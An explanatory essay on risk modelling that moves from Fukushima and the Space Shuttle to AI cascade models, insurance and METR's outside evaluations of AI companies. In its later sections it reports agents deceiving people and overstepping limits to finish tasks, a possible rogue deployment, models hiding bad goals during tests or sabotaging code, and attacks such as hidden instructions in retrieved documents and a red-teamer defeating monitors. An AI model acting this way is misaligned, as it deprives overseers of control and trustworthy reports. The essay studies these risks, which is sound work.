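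The Fukushima nuclear plant had plenty of backup equipment. When an earthquake cut off the grid on 11 March 2011, the diesel generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high came over defences built for waves of about 6 metres. It flooded generators, switchboards and batteries, many of them in basements, and left 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators unable to supply power. If the generators had failed independently, each with a 1 in 20 chance, the probability of losing at least 12 would have been far below one in a trillion. The generator that kept working was air-cooled and stood on higher ground, and operators used it to save two of the plant's reactors.

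The NRC study had dismissed tidal waves at American plants as "negligible risks", because designers had to allow for the largest waves they expected. At Fukushima the designers underestimated the waves, though better estimates were possible. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, the Stanford engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025) cites records of large earthquakes in the area going back to 840, which another analyst used after the accident to calculate the risk. Large earthquakes become more frequent in those records, though some older ones may be missing. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that waves could exceed 15 metres, but it hadn't raised its defences by 2011.

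### The Space Shuttle

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

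NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The second was Columbia, in 2003. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate of the risk per flight had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate had been.

Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts recalculated the risk of the early flights using what they had since learned about the shuttle's faults. Their estimate was about 1 in 10 per flight, so even the engineers had been too optimistic. At that rate, NASA had an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. The analysts put the risk of the last flights, which followed many repairs and redesigns, at about 1 in 90.

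Those 24 successes could not settle the argument in 1986, since by the 3/n rule they were consistent with any risk up to about 1 in 8. The damage on those flights was more informative. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on the booster rockets several times, but managers treated each safe return as evidence that the seals had a safety margin, until a seal failed on Challenger's last flight.

NASA had a more specific warning before it lost Columbia. Paté-Cornell and a colleague had studied the roughly 25,000 black tiles that protected the shuttle from heat during re-entry. They mapped where debris tended to strike, where the heat was greatest and which equipment lay under each tile. They estimated that tile failures would destroy the shuttle about once in 1,000 flights, about a tenth of the total risk, and recommended that NASA stop insulation from falling off the fuel tank. According to Paté-Cornell,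 NASA adopted some of their recommendations but not that one. A reviewer had rejected the study because it wasn't based on "data", by which he meant past shuttle losses caused by tiles.

In 2003 a piece of the tank's foam insulation hit Columbia's left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. The analysis had identified the insulation as the source of the danger, but the foam broke a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, and the analysis had covered only the tiles.

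### What the industries changed

After Three Mile Island, American regulators began to study near misses systematically. Before the accident, they had overlooked an obvious one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The same kind of valve had stuck open there in September 1977, and operators had also cut back the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone closed off the leak after about 20 minutes.

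In precursor analysis, engineers take a real event, mark whatever failed as failed in the event tree, and calculate how likely the rest of the accident was. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes using risk models this way to judge how serious an actual event was. In the sequence worked through earlier, losing the grid leaves a 3 in 100,000 chance of a core melt. If the backup cooling system fails as well, the chance is 1 in 5. Either event might harm no one, but the second is almost 7,000 times as likely to lead to a core melt.

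Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of the accident rate. If 1,000 reactor-years included 200 events of the first kind and one of the second, the expected number of melts would be 0.006 + 0.2 = 0.206, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. This is better than guessing what share of near misses become disasters, although it still depends on the event tree being right. The first large study of this kind, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1982, estimated 1.7 to 4.5 serious core accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for American reactors in the 1970s. The industry disputed this estimate, which was at least 34 times Rasmussen's.

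Fukushima led regulators to reassess floods, earthquakes and other external hazards. The European Union put its reactors through stress tests, in which operators had to work out what would happen if a flood or earthquake exceeded the plant's design limits. Even without knowing how likely such a flood is, operators can find that one more metre of water would disable every generator, which is a reason to move one uphill. American regulators required plants to keep portable pumps and generators in protected places, so that operators could use them even in an accident nobody had planned for.

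Governments also separated regulation from promotion. The United States split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. Japan separated them only after Fukushima, when it replaced a safety agency that belonged to the ministry promoting nuclear power. The NRC historian argues that risk analysis became more useful once analysts no longer had to prove that reactors were safe.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine risk estimates with fixed safety requirements. A fixed rule, such as requiring backup power in two separate buildings, still protects a plant when the risk estimate is wrong.

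### Paté-Cornell's defence of calculation

Paté-Cornell argues that analysts should calculate the risk of a disaster before it happens, using what they know about the system's parts and how they affect one another. She thinks purely verbal judgements, such as calling a risk "small", are worse, because people can't compare them consistently and tend to overlook shared causes. Such judgements also make it easy to dismiss a rare event without admitting it.

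In her example from medicine, a patient has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying or suffering brain damage from anaesthesia. Hospitals were most worried about anaesthetists who abused drugs or alcohol. Her analysis found that distraction and lack of skill caused more of the risk, and that regular simulator training would reduce the risk by about 16%. That figure comes from a model, not a measurement, but comparing the causes still gave hospitals a reason to change their priorities.

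The nuclear and shuttle cases support her most strongly where analysts compared risks. An error that doubles every estimate leaves their order unchanged, so Rasmussen's team could be right about small leaks even if its total was wrong. In 1979, the NRC likewise told its staff that they could use the study's figures to compare designs but not as the main basis for a decision. But a hazard that analysts have overlooked or dismissed won't appear near the top of a ranking.

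Hindsight also makes the analysts look more accurate, because people remember the warnings about small leaks and falling insulation that came true, and nobody has counted the similar warnings that didn't. Paté-Cornell's method also depends on analysts knowing the system's parts and how they can fail. Nuclear plants and aircraft largely meet this condition, but Jackson and colleagues argue that the most advanced AI does not.

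## Can models of cause and effect capture AI cascades?

Models of cause and effect can show how an AI failure might lead to a disaster and which safeguards matter most. But nobody has shown that such a model can give a reliable probability for a cascade among many AI systems. Most current models follow a path from one AI system to one kind of harm. Their inputs are largely expert judgements, and modellers can't check the results against real disasters because none of this kind have happened.

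### Why nuclear methods don't transfer directly

A reactor valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and engineers can list those faults in advance and look up how often each happens. An AI agent told to cut a company's cloud computing bill could fail in many more ways. It might delete the backups, switch off a security monitor or move medical records to a cheaper server abroad, and nobody could be sure the list was complete. Leaving a failure out of a fault tree in effect gives it a probability of zero.

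Jackson and colleagues see this as the main reason nuclear and aerospace methods are of limited use for the most advanced AI, which has general abilities and works in open-ended settings. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons. Engineers can't divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, the way they divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers. The model's decision rules come from training, so they are hard to inspect and may change with each release.

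These objections apply mostly to the causes of an accident. The harms are easier to list, since a country has a limited number of power grids, payment systems and water supplies. Analysts can start from the harms and work backward, even if they can't name every fault that might set off the accident.

### Listing hazards with PRA for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, "PRA for AI", adapts probabilistic risk assessment to these conditions. Assessors examine what an AI system can do, what it knows, what its setup allows (such as internet access), and whom or what it could harm. They take one of these four aspects at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They also consider what the system might do wrong and what harm it could cause by doing a task well.

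The assessors then trace each hazard step by step, forward from the system and backward from the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker slips a document with hidden instructions into the files an AI system consults. The system retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider.

The framework asks for ranges, or bands, instead of exact probabilities. Suppose that assessors are considering an AI-assisted attack on a payment system over the next five years. They put the chance that an AI system is capable of it at 50%, the chance that someone then tries at 4%, and the chance that the attempt succeeds at 10%. The overall chance is

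0.5 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.002,

or 1 in 500, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A loss of $10 billion falls in the third of six severity bands, which starts at $7 billion or 700 deaths. A table converts the two bands into a risk level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 9.

Wide bands suit the evidence, since two assessors who estimated 1 in 200 and 1 in 800 would get the same result. The table also lets assessors compare very different risks. A 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills 20 people and a one in a million chance of one that kills 3.5 million both get level 5, and their expected deaths are similar, at 2 and 3.5. But the published scale has a gap between its two lowest bands, so a chance of one in a billion, a common target for critical aircraft systems, fits neither.

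The final report card shows the highest risk level found in each group of aspects, so milder scenarios can't dilute a severe one. A system with one scenario at level 7 therefore gets the same headline result as a system with fifty such scenarios. A second table gives the number of scenarios in each band but doesn't combine them into a total risk.

For cascades, the framework lists "propagation operators", which are ways a harm can grow or change as it spreads. For example, a diagnostic program might be slightly biased against one group of patients. The small harms add up over many patients, other hospitals adopt similar programs, and doctors gradually adapt their habits to them. The list prompts assessors to look beyond the first harm, but they usually have to judge for themselves how much each operator adds to the harm.

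Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors still lack methods for modelling failures correlated across several AI systems, and call such methods the most crucial need in estimating uncertainty. The framework is also at an early stage. Its workbook came out in November 2024 as an alpha, or early test version, according to the project's page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*.

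### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

PRA for AI covers many hazards in little depth. The French nonprofit SaferAI instead models a few scenarios in detail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk by multiplying how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm it then does. For cyberattacks this becomes

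yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose that 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Now suppose that AI increases the number of gangs and the damage per success by 20% each, and the attempts per gang and the success rate by 50% each. The expected damage more than triples to about $65 million a year, although no single factor grows by more than half.

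In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. They divided each one into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and used past cases and security reports to estimate the damage without AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve problems of a given difficulty from two standard hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

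The team used a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the answers. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible damage levels instead of a single figure.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. To get more estimates, the team also had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts, but often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates also showed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. Jackson and colleagues add that this practice is circular, because it uses the same kind of program to estimate the danger as the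 kind being assessed.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated damage. They helped most with breaking into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. Murray and colleagues published their figures so that other experts could pinpoint where they disagreed, but advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models only cover AI up to the point where it can reliably solve every problem in the two tests, so they can't be used to estimate how much risk a more capable system would add.

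The methodology paper does not claim to cover "diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time", such as labour market disruption. A modeller could fit a faster cascade into the formula by raising the damage per success, but that would reduce the whole cascade to one number. If each failure triggers 0.95 others on average instead of 0.9, the expected number of failures doubles. That average depends on how the victims are connected, which scores on hacking tests do not measure.

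### How Bayesian networks handle shared causes

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. SaferAI uses these networks for its attack scenarios. Jackson and colleagues describe a separate proposal that uses them to judge whether an AI-assisted cyber threat has passed a set limit. Passing that limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

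A small network can represent a company that uses two AI programs to check its agents' commands. A monitor flags harmful commands, and a reviewer has to approve each command before it runs. Both programs use the same underlying model, which has a blind spot. Suppose that 5% of harmful commands fall in the blind spot:

| | In the blind spot (5% of harmful commands) | Outside it (95%) |
|---|---|---|
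| Monitor misses the command | 90% | 5% |
| Reviewer misses the command | 90% | 5% |
| Both miss it | 81% | 0.25% |

Each program misses about 9% of harmful commands overall. If their misses were independent, about 0.9% of harmful commands would get past both. The network gives 0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.0025, or 4.3%, which is five times as high.

Analysts can also use the network to update their estimates. Once they learn that the monitor has missed a harmful command, the chance that the command was in the blind spot rises from 5% to 49%, and the chance that the reviewer misses it too rises from 9% to 46%. An engineer who finds such a miss should therefore check straight away whether the reviewer caught the command.

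The arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, which is a serious limitation for modeling cascades. The two Amazon sellers whose programs kept raising the price of a fly textbook were in a loop, since each price affected the other. An analyst can add a new pair of prices for every round, but the diagram then grows with each one. Each event also needs a table of probabilities that doubles in size with each added yes-or-no cause, so an event with ten causes needs 1,024 probabilities and one with twenty needs more than a million. Assuming that each cause acts separately makes the tables much smaller, but leaves out failures that happen only when several things go wrong together.

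### The 1-in-8 estimate of losing control

A preprint posted in June 2026 estimated a 12.8% probability that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its 90% interval, 11.3% to 14.4%, is very narrow for an event with no precedent.

The calculation starts with six threats. Each has a starting probability and two or three safeguards, and control is lost if all the safeguards against a threat fail. These are the preprint's central values:

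| Threat | Starting probability | All safeguards fail | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself rapidly | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI deceives its developers | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats attempts to shut it down | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People misuse AI as a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

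The last column adds up to about 12.4%. The simulation gives slightly more, because some of the input ranges extend further upward than downward.

The interval is narrow largely because the simulation draws each of the 23 inputs separately, so high and low values mostly cancel out. But experts who are too optimistic about one safeguard may be too optimistic about all of them. If every input were high or low together, the same ranges would give a 90% interval of roughly 6% to 23%. The preprint's own sensitivity test also gives results well outside its interval: 8.2% when all six starting probabilities are set to their lowest values, and 17.9% when they are set to their highest.

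The model's structure matters as much as its inputs. The three safeguards against deception have failure rates of 60%, 50% and 45%. Multiplying these gives the 13.5% in the table, which is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, all three would fail 45% of the time. Assuming maximum overlap for all six threats would raise the total to about 38% with the same inputs.

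The simulation can't show whether its inputs are right, and some have little support. The preprint estimates a 50–70% failure rate for AI containment from role-playing games in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to release it. It also presents its agreement with published expert estimates as reassuring, although many of its inputs come from the same experts.

The preprint's conclusion that safeguards would contain most of the harm even if people lost control rests on a mistake. It is based on an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale, but that figure has already been multiplied by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that step, the result would be about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six different consequences.

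One of those consequences is a global cascade of failing systems. The model gives a cascade a 27.5% chance of following a loss of control, but doesn't describe how it would develop. The model's six consequences don't affect each other, so an infrastructure collapse doesn't make an economic breakdown more likely.

### Inventing disasters and pricing them

All these models depend on someone having thought of the right scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation" to produce more scenarios. One team writes them, underwriters price them, and decision-makers combine the estimates before the process starts again. For example, the writers might describe a faulty update that shuts down several cloud providers on payday. The underwriters might reply that the cost depends mainly on how long the banks' backup systems last, so the writers would specify that in the next version.

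The American terrorism exercise shows how much detail pricing requires. In its fictional scenario, a car bomb releases radioactive dust at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind from the southwest, so each insurer can look up which of its customers are in the dust's path.

That detail helps underwriters estimate the cost, but it can mislead them about the probability. People often find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers independent of the underwriters. They also expect pricing to calm some fears, since underwriters can give an elaborate but implausible story a very low probability. In their mathematical model, the process gives better estimates than past losses alone, but that result depends on assumptions about how well people can invent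 and price disasters.

The lead author, a political scientist at Harvard, has since turned the idea into a policy proposal. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the federal government should have insurers price the most severe AI risks, as it already does with hypothetical terrorist attacks.

Such an exercise could reveal connections that no single company can see. Suppose forty insurers each conclude that they could survive the failure of a large AI provider because they have passed part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers. If all forty used the same two reinsurers, officials who compared the answers would see that both reinsurers might run out of money, which would put the forty insurers in trouble too.

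### How insurers treat correlated losses

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies against AI errors, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost always pay between 70 and 130 claims a year, or about $100 million. If all the companies rely on one model and lose money only when it fails, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

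In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, responded by asking regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other insurers, such as Munich Re, sell cover for AI errors. They can cap what they pay each customer, but that doesn't protect them from 10,000 customers claiming at once.

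These exclusions would complicate Carpenter's proposal. An insurer that has excluded AI claims could truthfully report that an AI disaster would cost it almost nothing, while its customers bore the whole loss. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of the $5.4 billion that large American companies lost in the CrowdStrike outage, even without special exclusions. The exercise would therefore have to include uninsured losses too. AI accidents also lack the government support that terrorism insurance has had since 2002, when Congress agreed to share the largest losses after insurers had begun to exclude terrorism.

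### Checking a model of events that have not happened

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop with 22 experts on what AI risk models still can't do. Murray, Wisakanto and Lohn co-wrote the paper, so many of its criticisms come from people who build or propose such methods.

They worry most about validation. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but waiting for a record of AI catastrophes would defeat the purpose of modeling them.

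Researchers can still test some of the parts. For example, they can give novice hackers a task with and without AI and compare the results with the model's estimate for that step. Murray and colleagues also suggest checking the total. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and yearly losses don't change, its builders should look for the error. As with other checks against smaller accidents, passing wouldn't prove the model is right about catastrophes.

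Comparing against a world without AI is also becoming harder. As more attackers use AI, researchers have fewer recent examples of what people could do without it. In time, researchers may have to rely on experiments with volunteers.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. One alternative is agent-based modelling, which simulates many agents that follow set rules and react to one another. These simulations can include feedback loops, but the modeller still has to know how the agents would behave, and small errors in the rules could grow with every round.

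Several workshop participants regarded the results as lower bounds on the total risk because each model covers only some of the possible scenarios. The results are lower bounds only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high. Even a valid lower bound can't show that a system is safe enough to release, since the scenarios left out might be the worst ones.

### Using the models to find weak points

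Like Paté-Cornell, Jackson and colleagues argue that a model with the wrong total can still help people choose between safeguards. The company with two checking programs can serve as a test. It could improve both programs, so that each misses only 1% of harmful commands outside the blind spot instead of 5%. Or it could replace the reviewer with one that misses just as many commands overall, but whose misses are unrelated to the monitor's. The table shows how often both programs would miss a harmful command:

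| Harmful commands in the blind spot | No change | Improve both programs | Replace the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.33% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

If the company knows only that the blind spot covers between 1% and 10% of harmful commands, its estimate of the risk is uncertain by a factor of about eight. But replacing the reviewer is the better choice throughout that range, and stops being better only if the blind spot covers less than about 0.3%. Analysts who recommend a safeguard should therefore say how far their inputs could be wrong before the recommendation changes.

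A ranking still misses whatever the diagram leaves out, such as a cloud provider that both programs depend on. This is especially dangerous with cascades, because the important connections often run between companies, and no single company has a reason to map them all.

Still, drawing the diagram has some benefit even before anyone estimates a probability. To draw even this small network, the company has to ask its suppliers which model each program uses. If both suppliers name the same model, the company has found a weakness it can start to fix.

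## What can outside evaluators see inside AI companies?

Outside evaluators can now see a lot of what happens inside a few AI companies, including models the public has never used. But the companies mostly decide whether to let them in and how much of the evidence they may publish. Even an evaluator with full access to one company would miss many links through which a failure could spread, because those links run between companies or among their customers. Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that rely less on the companies' goodwill, but those laws also deal mainly with one developer or one model at a time.

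### A risk report on four companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model around the time of its release. But companies use new models themselves before selling them, and their internal agents may have more access to the company's code and computers than a customer's agent would. A release test can also miss changes in risk that happen without a new model, such as when a company starts letting an existing agent install software without approval.

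METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead covers whole companies. The nonprofit assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw text in which they reason before answering. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public details to disclose, and then wrote the public report.

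METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Like a detective, it asked about means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence:

| | Some of the evidence | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what harm could the agents do? | Six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own systems | Agents could finish some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth |
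| Motive: might they try? | Past incidents, including some that companies reported privately | Agents often deceived people or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of none that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial tests |
| Opportunity: would the safeguards stop them? | Information about companies' monitoring, and an attempt to defeat it at Anthropic | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied |

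A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. However, the models of the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and the software could read that reasoning. If the software had also read the researcher's notes, it would have detected the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models it was assessing.

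Overall, METR judged that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and events that summer tested the forecast. METR judged only what was plausible and did not estimate a probability.

A company-wide assessment still describes a particular month. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. At the pace of progress that the United Nations panel cites, agents could complete tasks two to five times as long after nine months. Anyone relying on the first report in December would have evidence about much weaker agents than those that existed by then.

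### What the companies could withhold

No company had the right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier work, when companies could review and approve certain reports before publication. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

METR also acknowledges that any company could have left the 2026 exercise without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its non-public information. If companies with serious weaknesses were more likely to leave, survivorship bias would make the industry look safer than it was. There is no evidence that any company left, but the terms would have kept a departure secret.

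The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the report leaves out some interesting supporting details without any notice.

METR also needed to stay on good terms with the companies. It says this affected the design of the exercise, including the option to leave silently, and made METR slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

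For anyone worried about common-cause failures, avoiding comparisons between companies is a bigger loss than leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim. Someone has to compare two companies' monitors to find out whether both overlook the same kind of attack. METR's security rules may make such comparisons harder even within its own staff. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The rules help persuade companies to share their secrets, but they also mean that fewer people can notice when two companies have the same problem.

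METR's funding is less of a problem. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story. The companies do give it free use of their models, which it needs for its research. A company that disliked METR's findings couldn't withhold payment, but it could refuse to take part in the next assessment.

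### Checking Anthropic's own risk reports

Evaluators can also check a risk report that a company has written about itself. METR did this for Anthropic in the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

A second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), followed in March 2026. It concerned the danger that Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had described eight ways this could happen, such as hiding weaknesses in code or skewing government decisions. METR read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The removed passages had little influence on its conclusions.

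METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought some of the supporting arguments were weak. Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small staff survey, and METR doubted that the survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR was also unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals during testing, partly because models can recognise that a test is artificial.

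METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But such a short record is weak evidence about rare failures, and even weaker evidence about sabotage, because if a model hid a flaw in some code, the flaw might cause no visible trouble until much later.

The review also shows what private access can add. Anthropic had scanned the training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. This and other information led METR to downgrade one of its objections. METR dropped another objection after Anthropic explained why the new model refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models did. The review does not include that explanation.

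A reviewer who starts from a company's report also tends to focus on the dangers the company chose. Only one of the eight dangers in Anthropic's report involved other AI developers: that Claude might sabotage their research. METR agreed that this risk was low, but said the argument assumed that no other major developer was using Claude at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards, and that Anthropic should have stated this assumption. Anthropic may know who its customers are, but it can't inspect their safeguards as easily as its own.

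METR did not always agree with the company, even when it had access. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR again criticised a staff survey, this time for its sample size and question wording.

### An assessment with most of the best evidence removed

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. According to Chan and Huamani, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI's help with the research was a major reason. It was confident that growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation. The estimate might not apply to messier work that a computer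 can't easily grade, and METR's own researchers disagreed about parts of it.

Readers can check very little of what outside evaluators see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

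The three exercises gave readers quite different things to work with:

| | March review of Anthropic's report | Frontier Risk Report | November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage risk from one model | Agents used inside four companies | The pace of research at one company |
| What METR saw | The full report and answers to its questions | Internal models and non-public information | Internal data and staff interviews |
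| What readers missed | Five passages with little influence on the conclusions | Some supporting details, not always with a notice | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR had deep access in the November work, but the public saw little of the evidence. The access was still useful because METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company knew. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also said that the public report understated how much research was accelerating, as Chan and Huamani note. Someone who read only the public version could not have discovered this understatement.

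A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full assessment. The head of the company's UK office refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but did not justify keeping it from Parliament.

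Anthropic has a safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one. If fast progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger. But Byrne's proposal would let more people check the evidence without giving it to competitors. Adding a second evaluator with the same access as METR could also achieve this, provided it reached its own conclusions before reading METR's.

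In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to investigate the important questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from each other's safety practices, and outside scientists could form their own views. Publication would also expose evaluators who had been too friendly to a company. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that outsiders will still have to trust evaluators not to lie.

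Access has meanwhile become more routine at Anthropic. In October the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should neither own shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has an interest in Anthropic's success because the two formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell AI services to other companies.

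All of this remains voluntary. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute. In a written answer from December, *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), a minister said that the government's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". Both statements can be true, since the institute may test many models but not one whose developer declines.

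### What full access would still leave out

If METR could read every document at all four companies and publish whatever it liked, it would learn much more about each company's agents, but not how they behave with other companies' agents. For example, a shop's ordering agent may run on one company's model and bargain with a supplier's agent that runs on another's. The first company's records, if it kept any, would show the messages from the supplier's agent but not the instructions or safeguards behind them. Evaluators would have to run the two agents together to see how they interact. Assessing the four companies separately leaves all six pairs of companies untested.

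Dependence among customers is even harder to see from inside an AI company. A hospital may buy scheduling software from one firm, which rents a model through a cloud provider, which gets the model from its developer. The developer may never learn that the hospital exists. The hospital's managers may not know which model the software uses, so they couldn't tell whether their backup uses the same one.

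Even companies that know their customers well can miss a danger that shows up only in their combined records. Suppose two AI companies each handle 100 units of demand, and the second has room for 20 more. Half of the first company's demand comes from customers who plan to switch to the second in an emergency. If the first company fails, 50 extra units arrive at the second, 30 more than it can handle, and its own customers may lose service too. An evaluator at the first company could see its customers but probably not their backup plans, while one at the second could see its spare capacity but not how many other companies' customers were counting on it.

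How a failure affects banks, hospitals or power grids also depends on things AI companies don't know, such as how long a bank can operate without its software or whether nurses can still schedule operations by hand. An AI company's records may show when a bank's agent stopped responding, but not that the resulting delay left another bank short of cash.

Putting more evaluators inside the companies would not fill this gap alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measurements are useful for judging Anthropic, but they would not show how many payment systems would stop working if Claude failed.

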